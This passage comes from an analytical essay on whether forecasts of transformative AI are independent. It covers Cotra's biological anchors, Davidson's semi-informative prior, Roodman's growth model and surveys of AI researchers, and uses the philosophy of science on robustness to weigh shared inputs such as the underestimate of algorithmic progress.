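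Davidson offers his result as a starting point and suggests that readers who find Cotra's report convincing should move their probabilities towards hers. Anyone who starts from his published 8% and does this will count her hardware prices, spending forecast and estimate for evolution twice. Starting from 5% or 6% avoids most of the double counting. In his report on growth, Davidson describes Cotra's probabilities as "broadly consistent" with plausible priors about when transformative AI might arrive. If those priors include his own, some of that consistency comes from her figures.

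His range for 2036, from 1% to 18%, partly reflects how much each estimate relies on his colleagues' work. The low estimate gives computation trials no weight, while the high estimate gives them 40% and starts most of its other trials in 2000, the date that depends on Carlsmith's figure.

All these percentages describe what it was reasonable to believe at the end of 2020. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. That figure is now more relevant, but it leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do, so it is a very incomplete guide to the future.

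### The links to growth

Growth economics also enters the semi-informative prior, though with much less effect. The most technical link is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 (he is not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report on growth):

rate of technological progress = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is above zero if past discoveries make new ones easier and below zero if they make new ones harder. If φ is less than 1, the equation implies that technology is proportional to total research effort raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in total effort then improves technology by a fixed percentage, which is 2.01% when φ is 0.5. Davidson gets his definition of a researcher-year trial by also assuming that each 1% improvement in AI technology is equally likely to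 produce AGI.

In his report on growth, Davidson explains the steady growth of the last century with models from the same family as those behind the semi-informative prior. The prior and his interpretation of the growth record therefore share a model of how research works.

However, the prior depends very little on that model. The exact value of φ drops out of the calculation as long as it is below 1, so economists who disagree about how quickly ideas are becoming harder to find would get the same probability of AGI. If φ were exactly 1, a trial would be one year of one researcher's work, and because the number of researchers grows exponentially, most of the probability would fall within a few decades. Davidson rejects this because the twentieth century's exponential growth in research did not speed up technological progress.

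The upper limit of 1/130 on the first-trial probability also comes from long-run history. Davidson supposes that two past developments transformed work and society as much as AGI would, presumably the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He assumes that the chance of another such development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. The accelerations in the growth record reflect much the same events. But Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300 is less than half the limit, so moderate changes to the limit would not change his central estimate. Even a first-trial probability of 1/130 would give only a 7.7% chance of AGI by 2036 under the calendar-year definition.

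One variation of Davidson's forecast uses GWP itself. If people have in some sense been trying to automate their work since 5000 BCE, all those years of failure should count, but ancient years should count for less than modern ones. One way Davidson does this is to weight each year by its growth in GWP. The years before 1956 then amount to 220 trials, and the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.7%. Weighting by French income per person instead gives 139 trials and 3.1%, so even large errors in the ancient data would hardly matter. A long history makes AGI by 2036 less likely in this calculation because it adds failures, whereas in Roodman's model a long history of acceleration makes the predicted explosion so near.

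The most visible link between biological anchors and growth is Cotra's definition of transformative AI by its effect on growth, but that definition plays no part in her calculation of training costs. Growth does enter her spending forecast, which assumes that spending on a single training run will eventually level off at 1% of the largest national economy and that this economy will grow by about 3% a year. That rate is the recent trend, which Roodman's model predicts will soon end. The exact rate matters little because, over 80 years, the difference between 2% and 3% growth changes the budget by a factor of about two, while Cotra's estimates of the computation required span 22 orders of magnitude.

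The two forecasts otherwise use different inputs. Cotra did not use the GWP series to estimate how much computation transformative AI needs. Roodman's fit uses no hardware prices, data on AI or estimates of the brain's computation.

### The six pairs

In the table below, "growth" means Roodman's projection and the economic theory Davidson used to interpret it. It excludes Davidson's own probability of explosive growth, because he calculated that directly from AI forecasts.

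| Pair | What both use | Importance of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors and biological anchors | Hardware prices, a spending forecast, estimates for the brain and evolution, data on algorithms, and the assumption that computation drives progress | Substantial: about a third of the prior's forecast for 2036 |
| Semi-informative priors and growth | A model of research, past transformative events and, in one variation, growth in GWP | Small |
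| Biological anchors and growth | The definition of transformative AI | None for the dates, but it affects what the forecast means |
| Survey and semi-informative priors | Experts' opinion that AGI is possible | Small |
| Survey and biological anchors | No number, dataset or model | None through inputs |
| Survey and growth | No number, dataset or model | None through inputs |

In setting his prior, Davidson cites the survey by Grace and colleagues as evidence that most experts think AGI is feasible in principle, which helps to justify the low weight he gives to AGI being impossible. He deliberately leaves out the dates the surveyed researchers gave. The researchers and the forecasters may still share errors that would not show up in a list of inputs.

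### Which shared inputs could cause shared errors

A mistake in an input that Davidson and Cotra share would not always push their forecasts in the same direction.

Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation is the most obvious input that Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts share, but an error in it would hardly affect their agreement. If the brain does a hundred times as much computation as Carlsmith estimated, Cotra's method requires a larger model and a more expensive training run, so transformative AI arrives later. In Davidson's evolutionary version, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from about 17% to 20%. The minimum computation for AGI would then be 10^23 FLOP, which training runs had only just passed by 2020, so there would be almost no relevant failures to learn from. The chance in his lifetime version falls slightly. His four methods combined still give about 15%, as they do if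 the brain does a hundredth of the computation Carlsmith estimated.

Cotra and Davidson also both relied on the same OpenAI research on algorithms. Cotra used it to forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce the cost of training. If algorithms improve faster than that research suggested, her forecast should move earlier. Davidson used it to compare the value of research with that of computation. Faster improvement from research makes each doubling of computation look less important, so his estimate falls. If one doubling of research effort is worth ten doublings of computation instead of five, his estimate from the ImageNet method with conservative spending falls from 7% to 4.4%.

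Hardware prices are a more serious problem, because cheaper computation brings AI closer in both forecasts. Davidson's estimate from computation trials would drop from 15% to about 12% if prices fell only tenfold between 2020 and 2036, instead of the hundredfold in Cotra's projection, and to about 9% if they did not fall at all. Cotra's dates would move later in both cases. Higher spending also brings AI closer in both forecasts, and its range is wider. Davidson's computation estimate is 11% in his conservative case, where the largest training run of 2036 costs $100 million, and 20% if that run costs $100 billion. The conservative case is out of date, because developers have since spent well over $100 million on single training runs.

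The most important shared input is the assumption that computation drives progress. If AGI depends mainly on insights that larger training runs do not supply, Cotra's method would be little help in predicting when it will arrive, because the date at which developers can afford the computation would no longer be a useful proxy. Davidson's computation trials would fail for the same reason, but his calendar-year and researcher-year estimates of 4% and 8% would be unaffected. Those two estimates are the main reason his prior remains a separate source of evidence. Agreement between Cotra's forecast and Davidson's computation trials should not reassure anyone who doubts the assumption, because both depend on it.

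None of these mistakes would change Roodman's median of 2047, and a mistake about output in the ancient world would not affect what Cotra expects a training run to cost.

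## Whether the surveys and the forecasters are independent of one another

Two forecasts that share no inputs can still depend on each other if the people who made them influenced one another. The survey of AI researchers shares almost no inputs with the other three forecasts, so it seems the most independent of the four. Colleagues at one organisation produced the other three, and they may have influenced one another in ways their calculations do not show.

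### The survey behind Karnofsky's table

Grace and colleagues collected their survey answers in May and June 2016, years before the other three forecasts appeared, so the respondents cannot have copied those forecasts. The survey could still have influenced the later forecasters, if they expected a sensible method to give a date around 2061.

Only about one in five of the researchers replied, and people with strong views may be more likely to answer the survey. The team compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. This rules out a large bias from those characteristics, but not from opinions about AI.

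The average also depends on who attends the conferences. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave even odds of machines beating people at every task within 30 years, or by about 2046, while those from North America gave 74 years, or about 2090. The survey's average is therefore close to Cotra's date in the 2050s partly because of the mix of people who happened to answer.

The wording mattered even more, since asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the 50% date by 77 years. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), participants received random subsets of the questions, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. Averaging hundreds of answers cancels individual mistakes but leaves any mistake that the question induces in everyone.

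### Newer surveys and panels

The same research group repeated the survey in 2022 and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, for which the group contacted researchers who had published at six leading venues instead of two and offered them $50 to take part. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded. The average forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of every occupation being automated by 2116.

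The 69-year gap has no agreed explanation. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider four specific jobs and name a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them more aware of the obstacles to automation. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

Another change of wording also moved the main result. Half the respondents gave the probability that the event would happen by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The two forms should be equivalent, but the 50% date was 34 years away in the first and 17 in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two results, which separately give about 2057 and about 2040. Its narrow statistical margin reflects the large sample and shows only that the team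 measured average opinion precisely.

A journal published this survey in October 2025, but its answers predate the last three years of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, still described the survey in early 2026 as the most recent large expert survey.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included 80 specialists in long-term risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting short-term questions. Participants forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI existed, which gave the question a clear way to resolve. Convergence Analysis, which studies AI scenarios, compared the two groups' final median answers in a 2024 review.

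| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 10% | 48% | 90% |

### What researchers know and what they react to

People who build AI systems know things that are hard to put into a model, such as which methods are disappointing in practice and which obstacles their colleagues expect to remove soon. There is also some evidence that their forecasts rest on different assumptions from those in the models. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that only half as much of each of five inputs had been available over the past decade. On average, respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computation would have slowed progress most, but they considered all five inputs important, and the differences were modest. Cotra's forecast and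 part of Davidson's prior rest instead on the assumption that computation is the main driver of progress, so the survey could still be right if that assumption is wrong. The evidence is limited, though, because so many respondents answered 0% or 100% that the team suspected they had misunderstood the question.

Understanding AI is also different from knowing how to forecast it. Karnofsky saw signs that the researchers were not thinking very hard about their forecasts. He compared relying on them alone to relying on solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, since such companies understand only part of the problem.

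The respondents' 50% date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI. The survey cannot separate the effect of better systems from the effect of public alarm. For 32 narrower tasks, respondents brought their dates forward by only one year on average, and they gave later dates for 11 of the tasks. That looks more like a change in general outlook than a response to particular abilities arriving early, although a small change in the expected pace of progress moves a distant date by more years than a near one.

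Convergence Analysis cites a 2023 survey in which 1,099 Americans gave a median of five years for human-level AI. Researchers gave 24 years for machines that beat people at every task, so they were not simply repeating public opinion. But researchers, traders in prediction markets and builders of forecasting models had all seen the same products. Sarma and colleagues call surveys, markets and models "independent" and treat their shared shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal for that reason. This overstates the strength of the signal, because the three groups that revised their forecasts in response to ChatGPT were largely interpreting the same piece of evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

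### Open Philanthropy's reports

By one count, six of the nine pieces in Karnofsky's table are Open Philanthropy analyses. Davidson wrote two of them, including the one on growth, which Karnofsky prompted and Cotra guided. The 2023 survey is also connected to this group, since its acknowledgements thank Cotra, Carlsmith and Alexander Berger, who had been co-CEO with Karnofsky. They could have influenced the choice of questions, but probably not the answers of the 2,778 researchers.

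Colleagues who talk every day tend to develop a shared sense of which results are plausible. A forecaster may then recheck the assumptions behind a surprising date but not those behind an expected one. This can bring forecasts closer together even if everyone is honest and no one borrows a figure. If this happened here, the effect was limited, since Davidson's prior and Cotra's forecast for 2100 are far apart.

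Karnofsky agreed with critics that the discussion was "too small, homogeneous and insular". He gave three reasons for taking its conclusions seriously anyway:

- Waiting for a mature field of experts could take too long, because AI might arrive first.
- Publishing the claims was the best way to attract whoever could refute them.
- Someone who ignores every idea without a robust consensus behind it will never be early to notice an important one.

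These are reasons to act before a consensus exists. They leave open how many separate opinions the existing forecasts represent.

Outside machine-learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed Davidson's on growth, and academics who study probability and uncertainty reviewed his prior. Carlsmith's report on the brain drew on more than 20 conversations with experts. Roodman's paper had no review of its own, though Davidson's reviewers saw much of its analysis. Karnofsky reported that some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but he saw no case in which a report contradicted a clear consensus. Outside reviews can find mistakes that colleagues miss, and Benjamin Jones's review changed how Davidson used the growth record. They are less suited to finding dependence between reports, because an economist reading about growth has no reason to notice that two other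 reports use the same forecast of hardware prices.

### The dispute over dissenting views

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy had settled on a bad forecast, with a median about 30 years away. He argued that this forecast controlled the organisation's funding and crowded out better ones. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the views that would decide whether MIRI received money. He asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner had directed substantial funds before ChatGPT appeared, and said that merely tolerating dissent in discussion would not count.

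Several people with inside knowledge replied in the comments under the LessWrong copy of the post. One, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that "30 years" fairly summarised its view around 2020, but thought this made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders preferred to prepare for an early arrival, where they could have more influence. Another pointed out that in 2016 Karnofsky had cited a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years as an important reason for making AI risk such a high priority. Karnofsky himself wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time on what to do if it was only ten, five or three years away. He now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031.

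These answers are fairly convincing about money, but the thread contains evidence both for and against the forecasters having thought independently. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, described an exercise he ran in 2017 with staff of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people each drew a curve of their probabilities for AGI without seeing anyone else's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Opinion in this small community therefore varied far more than a single published median suggests, and most of the dates were earlier than Cotra's. The philosopher William MacAskill had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy also generally expected AI sooner than the date forecast in her report.

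Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, for fear of drawing others into AI development. If this was common, the published forecasts agreed partly because people kept the early dates to themselves, but one anonymous recollection is weak evidence that it was. There is also some evidence that Open Philanthropy did not hold back early dates until they became respectable. A later report by Davidson pointed to an earlier arrival than Cotra's and came out two months after ChatGPT, but an engineer who worked on the report said its basic model existed by December 2021.

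The commenter from the funded research centre also thought that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy and others to Yudkowsky, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred. This is a problem for anyone collecting opinions, because ten people who each say "around 2050" may all be repeating Cotra's report.

### Platt's law

Yudkowsky made a more damaging accusation in a 2021 essay attacking biological anchors. He suggested that a model with enough uncertain parameters lets its author arrive at whatever date feels reasonable. He cited a rule, which he attributed to Charles Platt, that people always forecast strong AI about 30 years ahead. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050, 30 years after it was written. (She rounded to that year; Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* gives 2052, and Karnofsky's table gives 2055.)

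If Platt's law were strictly true, agreement between forecasts would not be evidence about when AI will arrive. Someone who would say "30 years" whether AI is near or remote provides evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, and so would a hundred such people combined.

We can test the law by comparing how far ahead different forecasters put the 50% date, including those in two older surveys. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, using a less demanding definition than the later surveys. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate 99% of the tasks people are paid to do.

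| Forecast | Made in | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's experts | 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| AI researchers, every task | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents | 2018 | 2068 | 50 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050–2055 | 30–35 |
| Roodman's model, infinite output | 2020 | 2047 | 27 |
| Davidson's semi-informative prior | 2021 | after 2100 | more than 79 |
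| Karnofsky | 2021 | 2060 | 39 |
| AI researchers, every task | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers, every task | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The number of years between a forecast and the date it predicts varies too much for a strict law. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also contradict the idea that researchers always put AI the same distance ahead. If they did, their date should have moved six years later, from 2061 to 2067, but it stayed almost fixed, so the distance shrank. Several forecasts, including Cotra's and Roodman's, do fall between 25 and 40 years ahead, though the events they predict differ enough that some of this closeness may be accidental.

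Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky made a similar point. He thought a trend line through past forecasts would not lie close to 30 years, and noted that his own median was 40 years away while some people who used Cotra's report had medians of 15 years or less. He found it more reasonable to make the weaker complaint that Cotra's date is suspicious because forecasters have long put such AI "a few decades" away. He answered that a few decades had been a good forecast. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used a comparison with the brain to predict human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. If transformative AI arrives by mid-century, Moravec was much closer than the many people who thought it too remote to consider.

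This is a better defense of Moravec than of the method. Someone who says "30 years" every year will eventually be right, and will be nearly right for some time before that, without learning anything about AI. A forecast is evidence only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Karnofsky acknowledged that his points were not arguments for the correctness of biological anchors.

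In the LessWrong thread, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who credits Cotra's work as the basis of his own, changed each parameter in her spreadsheet to the value he thought most accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, its users do not admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo replied that as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. His result counts against Platt's law, because using the model did not lead him to a date 30 years away. But a date from Cotra's biological anchors model is still partly the opinion of whoever chose the parameters. Two people who use the model are therefore less independent than two who use different methods, but more independent than two who copy the same output.

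### Checks that a reader can run

The simplest precaution is to ask forecasters for their view before they hear anyone else's, as Ord did. If they already know the published forecasts, it helps to ask for two answers, one from their own reasoning and one that takes account of what others think. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, usually gives figures close to the first kind "to avoid deference cascades", in which each person adjusts towards the apparent consensus and makes it look stronger to the next. The answers people reached themselves are better for combining forecasts, because combining the adjusted ones counts the views of the most admired forecasters many times.

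Asking what would change a forecaster's mind also helps show whether their forecast is independent. A forecaster who would move their date by a decade if chips stopped getting cheaper depends on the same input as Cotra, and one who would move it only if Cotra moved hers has no separate forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest specific triggers for reconsidering longer timelines, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. If two forecasters would respond to that trigger by the same amount, their next revisions will probably agree, and that agreement should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

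Comparing groups with different training also helps. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) pointed out that 72 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey had attended a conference on AGI and might be predisposed to expect it early. Only 29 came from a list of the most cited AI researchers. Walsh's own survey gave median dates of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, close to the median of 2057 for the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey. By contrast, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the conference people attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. Attendees of a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and with more certainty than attendees of the two broader conferences.

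In the persuasion tournament, the AI experts and the experts on existential risk gave probabilities within two percentage points of each other for 2050, while the superforecasters' probability was less than half as high. The superforecasters could discuss the question with the specialists and still disagreed, so they at least did not defer to them. But independent forecasters can still be badly wrong. According to a commenter in the LessWrong thread, the superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2030 to cost $100 million, which was far too low.

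## What agreement between the forecasts is worth

Davidson twice treats agreement between forecasts as support for them. In his report on growth, he calls Cotra's probabilities "broadly consistent" with expert surveys and plausible priors. In his report on semi-informative priors, he keeps the biological hypotheses because their similar results "seem to increase the robustness of the findings".

The agreement is looser than these phrases suggest. Elsewhere Davidson calls both Cotra's 80% and his own 20% by 2100 consistent with the predictions of AI practitioners, but the odds differ sixteenfold. If a survey is consistent with both figures, it can't support one over the other. The average answer in the 2016 survey was about 70%, or odds of 2.3 to 1. Those odds are fairly close to Cotra's and nine times Davidson's. The forecasts for 2036 look closer, at 8% and a little over 10%, but the agreement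 is mostly that AGI will probably not have arrived by then. Davidson's 8% also falls to about 5% without the figures he borrowed.

### When agreement is evidence

Scientists often trust a result more after reaching it in several ways, and philosophers of science call such a result *robust*. The philosopher William Wimsatt set out the reasoning in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). If each of n methods has a probability p of misleading us, and they fail independently, the probability that they all mislead us is p^n. Three methods that each fail 30% of the time would all fail only 2.7% of the time. If all their failures have the same cause, they would all fail 30% of the time. Wimsatt required the methods to be at least partly independent. As Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) recount in *Robustness analysis*, he warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people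 presume independence on weak evidence.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret than agreement between experiments. The biologist Richard Levins suggested in 1966 that if several simplified models share a biological assumption and give similar results, the results probably come from that assumption and not from the simplifications. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models with a common assumption are not independent, and that deriving a result several times adds no evidence about the world.

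Cotra's forecast illustrates the objection. She averaged several hypotheses about how much computation transformative AI needs. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander points out that keeping only the most plausible hypothesis barely changes the result. But the result still wasn't robust, because every version used the same forecast of how fast algorithms would improve, and that forecast was badly wrong.

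The philosopher Aki Lehtinen accepts that Orzack and Sober's argument holds for direct evidence of a robust result. But he argues that real models have many other results, and that evidence for those can support the robust result indirectly. Cotra's model has some support of this kind. It implied that AI would keep improving as companies spent far more on computation, and this happened. That improvement is better evidence for her assumption that computation drives progress than a second forecast built on it would be.

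Using different materials and theories does not guarantee independence either. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish this kind of separateness from probabilistic independence, which the multiplication requires. The survey and biological anchors are separate in that they share no inputs, but they could still be probabilistically dependent if researchers and forecasters underrate the same obstacle.

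Even real independence does not always make evidence stronger. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, imagine instruments that are either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or useless. A useless instrument gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth. If we have two positive reports about the same fact, we might expect them to be worth more if they come from two instruments. But a single useless instrument would have had to be lucky twice, so its consistency gives us more reason to trust it. One instrument provides the stronger evidence when:

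(1 − r) × (1 − a) > 1/2

If r and a are both 0.2, two positive reports from one instrument multiply the odds by 7.25, while one positive report from each of two instruments multiplies them by 5.1. A reader who started with a probability of 50% would end at 88% in the first case and 84% in the second.

This exception doesn't much help someone whose forecasts all come from one method. In Hartmann and Bovens's model, a useless instrument gives a fresh random answer each time, but a forecasting model with a wrong input gives the same wrong date however often we run it. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider drug trials that a sponsor may have biased. In their example, if a biased trial always detects a drug that works and wrongly approves fewer than 21% of drugs that don't, repeating the same experiment is better evidence than running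 two different ones. Claveau and Grenier (2017), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, find that variety can fail to help however likely the sources are to be unreliable. So we can't tell how much variety is worth without knowing how each method behaves when it is wrong.

Jonah Schupbach gives a more practical criterion in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. His main example is the jittery motion that the botanist Robert Brown saw in pollen grains suspended in water in 1827. Brown wondered whether the shape of the grains caused it, so he tried pollen from other plants. Then he tried inorganic powders, which moved too, and this ruled out any force peculiar to living matter. The experiments were far from independent, since they shared a microscope, a liquid and most of their procedure. They were valuable because each could rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not.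 On Schupbach's account, getting the same result from a new method adds support if the favoured explanation predicted that result and a remaining rival predicted a different one.

### Applying Schupbach's condition to the six pairs

Suppose the favoured explanation of the forecasts' dates is that transformative AI really will arrive around mid-century. For each pair of forecasts, the table gives a rival explanation for one forecast's result and whether the other forecast could have exposed it.

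| Result to explain | Rival explanation | Other forecast | Could it have exposed the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Cotra overrated computation | Survey | Partly |
| Biological anchors | Cotra overrated computation | Semi-informative prior | Only by counting years or researchers, and these versions gave much lower probabilities |
| Survey | Researchers overrate their own field | Semi-informative prior | Yes, and it gave a much lower probability |
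| Biological anchors | Cotra misjudged the brain or hardware prices | Growth | No |
| Survey | Researchers overrate their own field | Growth | No |
| Semi-informative prior | Davidson compared AI with the wrong technologies | Growth | No |

The survey and biological anchors are the only pair of forecasts whose agreement clearly adds evidence. Researchers who thought computation was a minor obstacle could have given a date in the next century, and on average they did not. However, the survey can't rule out that people of all kinds tend to place advanced AI a few decades away. Its date also depends so heavily on how the question was worded that a different wording would have removed the agreement.

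Davidson's prior could have differed from the survey's forecast and Cotra's, and it did. The difference doesn't refute them, because he deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, and people who know more may reasonably reach a higher figure. But it would be wrong to cite his prior as a third forecast that agrees with the other two.

The growth projection fails for a different reason. Roodman would have obtained 2047 whether the brain performs 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP per second, and whether AI researchers are realistic or overoptimistic. Because his result would be the same under every rival explanation, it can't rule any of them out. Growth economics can instead test the claim that the economy is incapable of explosive growth, which is how Davidson used it.

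Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, raises a further difficulty for agreement between models. The molecules in water can explain what Brown saw, but the arrival of AI in 2050 can't by itself explain why a computer model printed "2050" in 2020. We also have to suppose that the model can detect the truth, just as a scale's reading tells us someone's weight only if the scale works. Harris argues that Schupbach's account does not apply when the models make incompatible assumptions about the world. Cotra assumed that the largest economy would keep growing by about 3% a year, while Roodman's model has growth rising far above that within decades. One could reasonably reply that Cotra's date hardly depends on economic growth, so her model might be adequate for timing AI even if her growth assumption is false, but this gives no reason to think that Roodman's model is adequate.

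We can also use Schupbach's condition to judge Davidson's claim about robustness more fairly. In his biological hypotheses, Davidson set the initial chance of success without using other technologies as a guide, so these hypotheses could have shown that his results depended on that comparison. But he used the same forecasts of hardware prices and spending with every method based on computation, so a mistake in those forecasts would have gone undetected. The results were also only roughly similar, since the biological hypotheses raised his estimate, mainly because he gave half their weight to a recent date for the start of serious attempts.

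### The error in Cotra's forecast of algorithms

Six more years of data now allow a direct check for shared errors. Alexander uses a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with measurements from Epoch AI. The most important quantity is *effective computation*, the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their assumptions about spending and hardware prices were close. Most of the shortfall came from algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

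Cotra relied mainly on one study, the OpenAI research on ImageNet that Davidson also used. In that study, the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise the training of a system that nobody has built. On a logarithmic scale, her assumption of slower progress accounts for about a third of the gap between 30% and 200%, and the study accounts for the rest. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching the old classifier was an easy task. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model.

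Davidson repeated the assumption in a model he published in 2023. He extended Cotra's method to allow for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. His model contained the same underestimate, so it was less of a second opinion than it seemed. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030. Correcting the inputs therefore changed the date by 13 years, compared with ten years for the feature Davidson had added.

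The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective computation grows. As a rough calculation, suppose transformative AI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective computation than was available in 2020. This takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. If we correct only the rate of algorithmic progress, it takes about 13 years. The full models also allow growth to slow down and assign probabilities to many possible requirements, but they are sensitive to the same rate.

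Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that her model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which hardware and algorithms improve. A range of values would have shown how much the date depended on those rates. It would also have made agreement with other forecasts less impressive, because a wide forecast is compatible with many others.

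The figure of 200% is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates: a halving of the required computation every eight months from Epoch AI, a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and threefold a year from a study that adjusted the prices of open models for cheaper hardware. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because one is a guess and the other two measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate that the computation needed to match an existing ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, when improvements made after the main training run are included. We can be confident that 30% was too low, but we don't know by how much.

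### Which way the forecasts have moved

The forecasts that respond to news about AI have moved earlier since 2020. Those that ignore it have stood still or moved later.

| Forecast | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's own median | 2050 (in 2020) | 2040 (in 2022) |
| Davidson's extension of biological anchors | 2043 (in 2023) | 2030 with newer data (in 2025) |
| AI researchers, every task | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
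| Karnofsky | 2060 (in 2021) | about 2031 (in 2025) |
| Semi-informative prior, AGI by 2036 | 8% | 4.6% if no AGI by 2025 |
| Simplified growth formula, starting from 3% growth | 2081 (from 2020) | 2087 (from 2026) |

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, writes that the debate has shifted a long way. In 2016, defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 took an 8,500-word essay. People with "long timelines" used to say that advanced AI was at least 30 years away. Alexander says the discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. A commenter on Toner's essay objected that this describes only technology circles. When someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and said it wouldn't happen in their lifetimes.

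The forecasts may have moved together because the earlier ones shared an error, which people then corrected. This is clearly at least partly true for Cotra and Davidson's 2023 model, because we can identify the faulty input and recalculate the date. Superforecasters also greatly underestimated how much training runs would cost. That was a different mistake in the same direction, but two unrelated mistakes would be in the same direction half the time, so it is weak evidence of a common bias.

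The other explanation, that forecasters learned the same facts and responded sensibly, fits the survey better. The 2023 respondents answered in October, before the main paper measuring algorithmic progress in language models appeared in 2024, so they can't have been using that paper to correct Cotra's figure. But they had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. If those systems were evidence that transformative AI was closer, everyone who saw them should have moved their forecasts earlier.

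These explanations could both be true. Researchers and modellers may all have underestimated progress before 2022, then learned of their mistake from the same products. For someone combining forecasts, a shared error reduces the value of the old agreement between Cotra's date and the survey's. The new agreement on earlier dates is also of limited value if everyone was responding to the same news, even if those dates are well justified.

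So far, only Cotra's input has been shown to be wrong. Transformative AI, as she defined it, has not arrived, so we can't yet measure how wrong any of the forecast dates were. An underestimate of algorithmic progress may have partly cancelled an underestimate of the computation required.

### What growth has done since 2020

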